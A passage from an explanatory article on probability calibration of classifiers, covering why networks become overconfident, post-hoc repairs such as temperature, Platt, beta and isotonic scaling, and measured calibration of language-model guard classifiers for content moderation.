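| Share of new decisions that are right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average loss on training messages | 0.049 | 0.002 |
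| Average loss on new messages | 0.349 | 0.602 |

The best logit size for this filter would be 2.2, which gives a stated chance of 0.90. Raising the size from 3 to 6 lowers the loss on new messages only if the filter gets fewer than about 1.5% of them wrong. Larger logits are therefore harmless if accuracy rises enough to match, and *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes the same point about networks that sort images.

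*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves results for logistic regression with more features than training examples. In this setting, some choice of weights separates the yes and no cases in the training data perfectly, even when the labels are partly random. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in repeated small steps, makes the weights grow without limit while their proportions settle down. The loss on new data also grows without limit, and the scores stay a fixed distance from the true probabilities. If training stops at the right moment, the scores approach the true probabilities as the amount of training data increases.

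Checking calibration on the training data can't reveal overconfidence on new data. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked ECE while they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes. ECE on the training images rose at first, then fell towards zero as the network fitted them. On new images it often didn't fall, and sometimes rose. The gap was largest with Muon, a recent training algorithm, which produced unusually large logit differences, almost no calibration error on the training images and severe overconfidence on new ones.

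### The 2017 measurements

Most research on this problem goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A 2005 study had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

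Confidence here means the probability a network gives its chosen class, which for a yes/no classifier is the larger of s and 1 - s. The researchers measured ECE with 15 bins for several kinds of network on six image datasets and several text datasets. They also divided each network's logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. The table shows some of the results.

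| Data | Network | ECE | ECE after one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.018 |
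| Reuters news articles, 8 topics | Three-layer text network | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but was right 72% of the time. The networks with the lowest ECE, on Reuters articles and on photographs of house numbers, also made very few errors, so they had little room for overconfidence. The effect of temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, fits the account of growing logits. If the main problem is that the logits are all too large by about the same factor, this division should remove most of the miscalibration. On CIFAR-100, it removed more than 90% of the ResNet's ECE.

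Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider, although the error rate fell. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to speed up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the step size. They then varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, on a 110-layer ResNet. Increasing it kept lowering ECE well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that these choices cause miscalibration and could not explain the effect of batch normalisation.

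Their training curves show why developers might not notice. In one run on CIFAR-100, both the loss and the error rate on new images fell sharply when the researchers reduced the step size. After that, the loss rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who picks the version with the fewest errors therefore gets a network whose probabilities have already become less accurate.

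### Newer networks

The 2017 results suggested that better networks would be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found no such general trend. Two of the most accurate families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated, and remained so after temperature correction. Unlike most earlier designs, neither uses convolutions, which are layers that detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image.

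Within most families, larger models were a little worse calibrated and clearly more accurate. Neither model size alone nor the amount of data could explain the differences between families. For one ResNet-based model, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its corrected ECE at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the type of architecture matters, but they did not isolate which aspect of it is responsible.

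More recent image models can be underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Fitting one temperature reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. Before this adjustment, ConvNeXt's ECE was higher than the 0.055 that Guo and colleagues had measured for a ResNet, but its error was underconfidence rather than overconfidence.

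Hekler and colleagues list architecture, very large initial training sets and stronger regularisation (measures that limit memorising) as possible causes, but did not try to separate their effects. They then adapted four types of network to medical images, using sets that ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on these sets. Networks that made more errors were again worse calibrated, and convolutional networks had lower ECE than transformers on all four sets. A developer can't infer from a network's age or benchmark results whether its scores will be too extreme or too cautious on a new task.

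### Plain logistic regression is overconfident too

A model can be overconfident without memorising its training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied ordinary logistic regression with far more examples than features, on data generated by a logistic model, so the model had the correct form. They proved that scores above 0.5 are still higher than the true share of yes labels among cases with that score, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples. By symmetry, scores below 0.5 are too low.

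Trained networks become overconfident because they fit chance patterns in the training sample. If "Tuesday" appears by chance in a few more harmful messages than harmless ones, the word gets a small positive weight that doesn't help classify new messages. Thousands of such weights add noise to every logit. A very high logit is probably partly noise, so the message's true logit is likely to be lower.

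Suppose the true logits of messages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise adds a variance of 0.5. Messages that the filter gives a logit of 2 then have an average true logit of 2/1.5, or 1.33. The filter scores them 0.88, but only about 78% are harmful. According to the formulas of Bai and colleagues, one feature for every ten examples produces roughly this much noise. With twice as many examples, the overconfidence falls by about half.

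The proof assumes inputs that follow a normal distribution and a model trained without any penalty on its weights. In simulations with 100 features, the formula matched the results closely, even with only 400 examples. The researchers also ran logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each, where neither the inputs nor the labels fit the assumptions, and it was again overconfident. (They also built an S-shaped function to use in place of the sigmoid that gives slight underconfidence, but only for scores between 0.50 and 0.51.)

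### When a low loss does give calibration

Training on a proper scoring rule thus produces good calibration in some networks and poor calibration in others. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed that a classifier is nearly calibrated if and only if no gradual adjustment of its final scores would lower its loss by much.

The earlier filter, which has a single weight for threatening words, doesn't meet this condition. Replacing its scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the true shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 would lower the mean squared error from 0.190 to 0.170, but the filter can't make this change with one weight.

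If only 80% of the messages scored 0.95 are harmful, replacing 0.95 with 0.80 lowers the expected value of any strictly proper penalty. So if no replacement lowers the penalty, the scores are calibrated. Real networks can't be expected to pass this test for every possible replacement, so Błasiok and colleagues allow only adjustments that change gradually from one score to the next. Let g be the largest reduction in squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. They prove that the smooth calibration error is between g/2 and √g. For the word-count filter, g is 0.02, so the smooth calibration error must be between 0.01 and 0.14, and its actual value is 0.02. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the logits are adjusted instead of the scores.

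The condition is that no gradual adjustment of a model's scores would noticeably lower its loss. Deep networks plausibly meet it more often than logistic regression does, because a few extra layers can compute such an adjustment. A developer competing for the best results would probably have added those layers if they noticeably lowered the loss. Standard training may also find such a simple improvement without extra layers, though Błasiok and colleagues call this idea speculative.

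All of this applies to the loss on new data. A network that has memorised its training set scores every training message near its label, so no adjustment can lower the training loss much. Dividing the logits of the 110-layer ResNet by one number was an adjustment of this gradual kind, and it helped a great deal on held-out data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image networks were poorly calibrated because developers trained them on small datasets until the networks fitted every example. With today's huge datasets, the training loss is a much better guide to the loss on new data.

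*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss starts to rise. This suggests that a developer who builds a guard model by training a well-calibrated language model for many passes over a small set of safety labels may recreate the conditions that produced the overconfident classifiers of 2017.

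### A guarantee with a penalty on the weights

Błasiok and colleagues assumed that training minimises the loss over the whole population, which is impossible in practice. Fujisawa and Futami proved an upper bound on calibration error for training on a finite sample with an L2 penalty (one proportional to the squared size of the weights) of strength λ. On the training data, the bound scales with √λ. For new data, it has an additional term proportional to 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of examples, to account for memorisation. This term shrinks as the penalty grows, while √λ rises, so an intermediate penalty gives the lowest bound.

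The guarantee covers yes/no labels and kernel methods, an older type of model that scores a case by its similarity to the training examples. It does not cover deep networks. With several input variables, only the weaker guarantee mentioned earlier holds. Even with one input variable, a million examples and the best choice of λ, the formula guarantees only that the smooth calibration error is below about 0.35, while the miscalibrated five-score filter from the previous section had an error of 0.026. In experiments on artificial data, the error followed the predicted U-shape, high for very weak penalties and strong ones. With cross-entropy, an extremely strong penalty brought the error back towards zero, because the model gave every case the base rate.

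### What developers can change during training

Early stopping keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out data, before the logits grow too large. In the CIFAR-100 run of Guo and colleagues, this would have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It also requires labelled data that can't then be used for training. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues requires a stopping time that depends on the true weights, so a developer can only approximate that time by watching the held-out loss.

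With weight decay, the logits stop growing when the penalty for a further increase outweighs the gain in cross-entropy. Weight decay works much like early stopping. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights at each stopping time and those under an L2 penalty of matching strength differ in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The best setting for calibration can be worse for accuracy, as it was for the 110-layer ResNet, and too strong a penalty produces underconfidence. *LiST* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a direct limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input. Tight limits made networks underconfident and loose ones left them overconfident, with a single best value in between on the datasets tested.

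With label smoothing, training no longer pushes logits to grow without limit, because a target of 0.95 gives the lowest loss at a logit of 2.9. But the developer has to choose the amount of smoothing without knowing how overconfident the network would have been. Minderer and colleagues trained the same image network with several amounts. Before any correction, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE. After they fitted a temperature to each network, the one trained without smoothing was best, so they recommend leaving smoothing out and correcting the scores afterwards. Only one model family in their study was trained with label smoothing, and it was also the only one that was strongly underconfident.

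Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 - q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the correct label and γ is often 2. Examples that the network already gets right then count for very little. Raising a correct logit from 3 to 6 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.046 but the focal loss by only 0.0001, so training does little to raise it further. Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, and for the ten messages with three yes labels, it is lowest at a score of about 0.42, not 0.3. It can cancel out some overconfidence, but a network that would be well calibrated under cross-entropy would come out underconfident.

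In an ensemble, developers train several networks from different starting weights and average their scores. Networks that memorised different accidental details give different scores to hard new messages. If five of them score a message 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.02, the average is 0.60, while a message that all five score 0.99 stays at 0.99. Averaging also often improves accuracy. However, five networks take five times as much training and computation as one, and averaging can't correct a mistake they all share. If the networks are underconfident, their average is even more so.

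Two recent proposals change the training steps or the loss. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removes the part of each step that points along the current weights, since moving in that direction mostly makes the logits larger. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the network was as accurate as with ordinary training and less overconfident. Morosini and colleagues add a term to the loss that controls how far the correct class's score is above the highest score of any other class, and report better calibration on new images with no loss of accuracy. Both methods were tested on small image tasks, so whether they would help guard models is unknown.

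*h-calibration* (2025) criticises most of these remedies for having no proven connection to calibration error, and notes that all of them require retraining. A service that rents its filter from another company usually can't retrain it.

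## Can a miscalibrated score be repaired after training?

Often it can, and nobody has to touch the classifier itself. A service that rents its filter from another company can still record the scores the filter returns for messages that its own staff have labelled, and fit a small correction to them. Every method follows the same recipe:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
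2. Run it on held-out messages and pair each score with its label.
3. Choose a simple family of maps from old scores to new ones, and find the member with the lowest cross-entropy (or another proper penalty) on those pairs.
4. Test the corrected scores on further labelled messages that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 2 needs labelled messages that the classifier was not trained on. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) point out in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* that if an overfitted classifier scores every harmful training message above every harmless one, the best-fitting correction turns all scores into 0 or 1. Developers who are short of labels can rotate which part of the data they use to fit the correction. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) trained a classifier on two thirds of the data and fitted the correction on the remaining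 third. They repeated this for each third and averaged the three corrected classifiers.

Step 3 uses a proper penalty instead of ECE because a map that sends every score to the base rate would get an ECE near 0. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain in *CalArena* that no map that sees only the scores can lower the refinement part of a proper penalty, so if the expected Brier score falls after the repair, calibration must have improved. Blurring useful distinctions between cases raises the Brier score.

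### Stretching and shifting the logit

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. It divides the logit z by a temperature T before applying the sigmoid:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(-z/T))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A score of exactly 0.5 doesn't change, because its logit is 0.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(-(az + b)))

Setting a = 1/T and b = 0 gives temperature scaling again. Platt (1999) devised the method for support vector machines, whose outputs are unbounded numbers rather than probabilities. Platt trained the machine as usual and then fitted a sigmoid to its outputs. If the held-out yes and no cases separate perfectly, the best a is infinite, so Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets, (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for yes and 1/(N₋ + 2) for no, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of yes and no cases.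 With 10 yes cases and 90 no cases, the targets are 0.92 and 0.01. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin et al., 2007) gives a fitting procedure that avoids numerical problems.

The next table applies several corrections to the five-score filter and its 1,000 messages. The values of T, a, b and c are hand-picked illustrations. (They are reasonable picks. Minimising cross-entropy on these messages would give almost exactly T = 1.5 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.63 and b = -0.22 for Platt scaling.)

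| Original score | Temperature, T = 1.5 | Platt, a = 0.6, b = -0.2 | Beta, a = 0.8, b = 0.42, c = 0.2 | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE: 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0 |

Temperature scaling more than halves the ECE, but every corrected score except the middle one is now too high. Together they predict 359 harmful messages when staff found 330, a total the original scores matched. The low and high scores need different temperatures. Turning 0.05 into 0.10 requires a T of 1.3, while turning 0.95 into 0.80 requires 2.1. A single T between these values moves the low scores too far toward 0.5 and the high scores not far enough, which leaves both too high.

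The shift b in Platt scaling changes which score stays the same. With a = 0.6 and b = -0.2, that score is 0.38 instead of 0.5, so scores between 0.38 and 0.5 now go down too, and the high scores fall further than the low ones rise. The predicted total drops to 336, but messages that correctly scored 0.50 now get 0.45, which is too low.

### Beta calibration, binning and isotonic regression

Beta calibration, the method of Kull and colleagues, gives each end its own stretch. For an old score s, it computes the new logit as

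a ln s - b ln(1 - s) + c

and passes it through the sigmoid. Near 0 the first term varies most, so a controls the low scores, and near 1 the second term does, so b controls the high ones. If a and b are equal, the formula is Platt scaling on the logit. If both are 1 and c is 0, the scores don't change at all.

Applying Platt's sigmoid to the score itself, not to its logit, damages a classifier that was already calibrated, because no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged. Berta and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a widely used software library, applies the sigmoid this way. If a perfectly calibrated filter has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting sigmoid of the raw score turns 0.01 into 0.07 and 0.99 into 0.93. On a set of satellite data, Kull and colleagues found that this version of the method raised the log loss of AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many weak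 rules, from 0.041 to 0.053, while beta calibration gave 0.040. Over 41 datasets, beta calibration had the best average rank on log loss with AdaBoost, 1.27 out of 4, followed by the sigmoid at 2.41, isotonic regression at 3.12 and no repair at 3.20.

Histogram binning cuts the range of scores into bins and, without assuming a formula, replaces every score in a bin with the share of yes labels among the held-out cases there. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, used it to improve naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every piece of evidence as independent. For the five-score filter, with one bin per score, the new scores are the last column of the table. All messages in a bin get the same score, so binning discards any ranking inside the bin. It can also reverse the order of two neighbouring bins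 if, by chance, the lower one has a larger share of yes labels.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It finds the rising step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier for reliability diagrams. Researchers usually credit *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2002) with introducing it for calibration. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it can be unreliable at the lowest and highest scores. If the 12 lowest-scoring held-out messages all happen to be harmless, it gives them a score of exactly 0, and a single harmful message that later falls in that range makes the log loss infinite. It also gives different old scores the same new score wherever the function is flat. A variant, centred isotonic regression,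 removes most of these flat stretches by drawing straight lines between the middles of the steps.

### How many labels each method needs

In the table, the ECE falls steadily as the maps gain adjustable numbers, from 0.029 with one to 0 with five. But the maps were fitted and tested on the same 1,000 messages, so this does not show that the map with five is best. The share of 0.65 comes from 100 messages, and a share estimated from that many is typically off by 0.05 from the true rate. On new messages, scores set to the five observed shares would have a true ECE of about 0.02, roughly the ECE of a fitted Platt map on the table's data.

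With fewer labels, maps that aren't restricted to a formula do worse than Platt scaling. On messages like these, 1,000 labels determine Platt's a, which stretches the scores, to within about 0.04, and b, which shifts them, to within about 0.08. With 100 labels the margins grow to about 0.13 and 0.27, so a developer could still get a useful estimate of a but couldn't be sure whether b should be positive or negative. If those 100 messages were split into ten equal bins, each bin would hold ten, and in a bin where 30% of messages are really harmful, the measured share would typically be off by 0.14. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that, to reach a calibration error of ε, scaling methods need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², provided their formula can fit the distortion, while histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε².

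Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured the trade-off on eight yes/no tasks, using 32 to 8,192 held-out cases. For all nine types of classifier they plotted, Platt scaling had a lower squared error than isotonic regression until the held-out set reached a size somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was as good or better. These counts include both yes and no cases, and in most of the tasks 10% to 50% of cases were yes. At a base rate of 3%, 1,000 random messages contain only about 30 harmful ones, so the service would need many more messages.

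Flexible formulas overfit too. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images to fit matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters for a network with 100 classes. It raised the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.255, whereas fitting a single temperature cut it to 0.013.

Shen (2026) tried the corrections with few labels in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Eleven small open language models answered multiple-choice questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The label was whether the answer was right. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each of two question sets and tested them on the remaining 1,271 and 617. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE in 6, usually by a small margin,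 and the two tied in one.

Temperature scaling sometimes did much worse than Platt scaling. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions but gave high confidence scores, so its ECE was 0.687. The best temperature reduced this only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Dividing a positive logit by any temperature leaves it positive, so confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and it is right a quarter of the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.25. Platt scaling also shifts the logit, and two hundred labels were enough to fit a shift that removed most of the error. With so few labels, Platt scaling can also do slight harm. The ECE of the best-calibrated model on the science questions rose from 0.023 to 0.033, though a difference that small could be chance.

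### Which repair suits which classifier

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed that the scores of different kinds of classifier err in different directions. They trained ten kinds on 4,000 cases per task and used 1,000 more to correct the scores.

- Support vector machines and boosted trees (a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the ones before) crowd their scores towards the middle, so their reliability diagrams are S-shaped. Platt's sigmoid fits this well.
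- Naive Bayes pushes scores towards 0 and 1 because it counts overlapping evidence several times. Kull and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the classifier sees the same clue k times and its logit comes out k times too large. With three copies, a clue that justifies a score of 0.70 produces 0.93. Dividing the logit by 3 repairs this exactly, but a sigmoid of the raw score can't.
- Random forests, which average many decision trees, rarely get close to 0 or 1. Any tree that strays from 0 can only stray upwards, which lifts the average.
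- Logistic regression and the small neural networks of the time needed no repair, and small held-out sets made them worse.

Random forests, bagged trees (which also average many trees) and neural networks gave the best probabilities before repair, but boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best ones afterwards. Boosted trees already separated the cases well before repair, and only the scale of their scores was wrong.

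Guo and colleagues, writing about much larger networks in 2017, preferred temperature scaling, which outperformed every other method they tested on most of their image tasks. It did less well in later comparisons on other kinds of data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression came within 0.01 to 0.03 of each other on ECE, while switching to temperature scaling could raise ECE by as much as 0.19. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, found isotonic regression best for four of five classifiers. Temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Some failure is expected there, because weighting yes cases five times as heavily multiplies the odds that training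 aims for by five. That adds a constant to the logit, which temperature scaling can't remove because it only divides the logit.

The broadest comparison, by Berta and colleagues, covers nearly 2,000 pairs of dataset and model, about 1,160 of them for yes/no tasks. They ranked repair methods by how much each lowered the Brier score on test data, and reported the share of rival methods each one beat. In 832 yes/no experiments with older models for tabular data, the best methods beat about 60% of rivals and leaving the scores unchanged beat about 50%, so repair helped little. In 314 experiments with newer tabular models, the best three each beat more than 70%. On image networks, the best beat over 80% and leaving the scores unchanged beat under 20%, but this result comes from only 13 experiments.

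Averaged over the three groups, the best methods were Platt scaling on the logit, beta calibration, and quadratic scaling, which adds a z² term to Platt's formula. Sigmoids of the raw score, binning and standard isotonic regression did worse, and binning often gave a worse Brier score than no repair. Binning did well on ECE, which may explain part of its reputation, since ECE with 15 bins doesn't reflect the distinctions between scores that binning removes. Berta and colleagues did not test language models. For a service with a yes/no filter and a few hundred labels, Platt scaling on the logit still seems a sensible default, and beta calibration seems the next method to try with more labels.

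### The error that scaling hides

Kumar and colleagues showed that the error left after temperature or Platt scaling is larger than papers usually report. Scaling produces a continuous range of scores, so researchers have to group them to measure ECE, and this hides errors that cancel within a group. They prove that the grouped error never exceeds the true calibration error, and they construct cases in which the grouped error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also applied Platt scaling to an image network using 20,000 photographs and measured its calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) on 25,000 others. The error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 groups and at least twice that with finer groups.

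Their own method fits a Platt-style curve, divides its outputs into groups of equal size, and gives each case the average fitted value of its group. Within a group, the fitted values vary less than the raw labels that histogram binning averages, so the group averages are steadier. With 100 groups, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as large on ImageNet. Because the method returns only a fixed set of scores, a developer can also measure the remaining error. However, it loses some detail within each group, which the Brier scores in *CalArena* penalise.

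### What no map of the scores can do

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive a, and beta calibration with positive a and b are strictly increasing maps, so they leave the ranking unchanged, as halving every score did. Blocking messages that score above 0.90 before the table's Platt repair is the same as blocking those that score above 0.75 after it. But if the threshold stays at 0.5, the repaired filter lets through messages that used to score between 0.50 and 0.58.

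Repair therefore has a limited effect on the overall accuracy of the scores. The filter's Brier score falls from 0.154 to 0.150 with temperature scaling and 0.149 with Platt scaling, and no map of its five scores can get below 0.148 on these messages. In Shen's results, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, and after repair its stated confidence was off by only about 0.05 on average. But a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The repaired confidence reflects the model's overall accuracy but gives almost no help in finding its wrong answers. Shen also tested a rule that lets a model answer alone only when the calibration data guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 20%. Even with repaired confidences, the rule approved only 3 of the 22 combinations.

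Remapping the score also can't separate different kinds of message that have the same score. Suppose that 50 of the 100 messages scored 0.75 are trash talk between players of an online game, of which staff marked 20 harmful, and the other 50 are messages to strangers, of which they marked 45 harmful. Moving all 100 to 0.65 is correct for the group as a whole, but the risk is 0.40 for the messages between players and 0.90 for the messages to strangers. *Local Calibration* (2021) notes that the standard methods all learn a transformation of the confidence alone and aim to lower ECE, which averages over such differences. If the service knows which messages come from games, it can fit a separate correction for each kind, provided it has enough labels for both. If it doesn't, it has to retrain the filter with an input that distinguishes them.

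## How well calibrated are the language models used as safety classifiers?

The raw scores of most language models tested as safety classifiers are overconfident, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. A correction fitted on labelled examples usually removes much of the error. Newer models do better on some safety tasks, but there is less evidence about them.

### Nine guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a 2025 conference paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve labelled datasets, some made up of user prompts and others of chatbot answers. For each text, they computed probabilities from the guard's two label tokens (such as "safe" and "unsafe") and used the probability of the chosen label as the guard's confidence. They left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as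 probabilities. The table gives the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over seven sets of prompts and four sets of answers.

| Guard model | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 0.220 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 |
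| MD-Judge | not tested | 0.114 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | not tested | 0.178 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | not tested | 0.280 |

Researchers typically call an ECE above 0.10 poor, and all the averages are above that. ECE also varies widely between test sets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 0.681 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure means that it confidently called a large share of those requests safe.

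The calibration errors were mostly overconfidence. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 0.9 and 1, yet their ECEs were 0.286, 0.205 and 0.197. Calibration was worse on adversarial prompts, where WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 0.349.

These figures may understate how far the scores are from the actual chance of harm. They compare a guard's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right, so an error on "unsafe" verdicts can cancel an opposite error on "safe" ones. Suppose a guard gives half the messages a score of 0.9, of which 80% are harmful, and the other half a score of 0.1, of which none are. Its confidence is 0.9 for every message and it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. But both groups' scores are 0.1 too high as estimates of the chance of harm.

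Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, helped and was the better choice for answers. Contextual calibration was very effective for prompts. It comes from earlier work on language models that favour one answer whatever the input. The method gives the model a text with no content, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting score as bias. If that text gets 0.2 for "unsafe", its logit is -1.39. Subtracting that from every logit moves the text's own score to 0.5 and raises a message's score of 0.5 to 0.8.

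Contextual calibration shifts the logits without stretching them, which makes it Platt scaling with a = 1 and a value of b that can be set without labels. A service can therefore use it on the first day of a new policy. However, it assumes that a blank text should score 0.5, which is hard to defend if 3% of the messages on the service are harmful. Unlike temperature scaling, it also can't correct logits that are too large in both directions.

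Liu and colleagues attribute part of the miscalibration to verdicts that depend on a single token, and part to a training objective that doesn't match the classification task. They recommend that developers publish calibration results with every new guard model.

### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compares dedicated guards with general-purpose language models on the same items. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, about 1,400 in all, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. They include chatbot exchanges, safe questions that look dangerous, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups. Hu converted the original labels into answers to a single question, whether a moderator should flag the text. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 150 of the items without seeing the converted labels, and both agreed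 closely with them (kappa 0.89 and 0.87).

Each general model had to choose between option A, flag the content, and option B, don't flag it. Hu computed the score from the probabilities of the two option tokens. The six general models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The table shows how their failures differed.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
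|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because of differences in how it was run. Among the other five models, ECE runs from 0.127 to 0.368. OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of the harmful items, the most of the five. It was right only 68% of the time, but it was also less confident than the others, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

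Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on harmful items (error 0.030) but badly calibrated on benign ones (error 0.730), because it flagged almost everything with high confidence. Half the items were harmful, and so were only about 52% of the texts it flagged, so a flag was almost no evidence of harm.

The errors by class show whether a model leans toward calling messages harmful or benign, but they don't measure calibration in the usual sense. Even a perfectly calibrated filter has errors within each class. Suppose it gives 100 messages a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are harmful. It is right about all 70 harmful messages with a confidence of 0.7, a gap of 0.3, and wrong about all 30 benign ones with the same confidence, a gap of 0.7. A service also can't use these errors to adjust a score, because it doesn't know the class of a new message.

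### One temperature per model

Hu fitted a temperature for each model on a random half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The last column shows the ECE of a second confidence score, which each model output in the same reply as a number from 1 to 10 and Hu rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Temperature | Token ECE before | Token ECE after | Written ECE |
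|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
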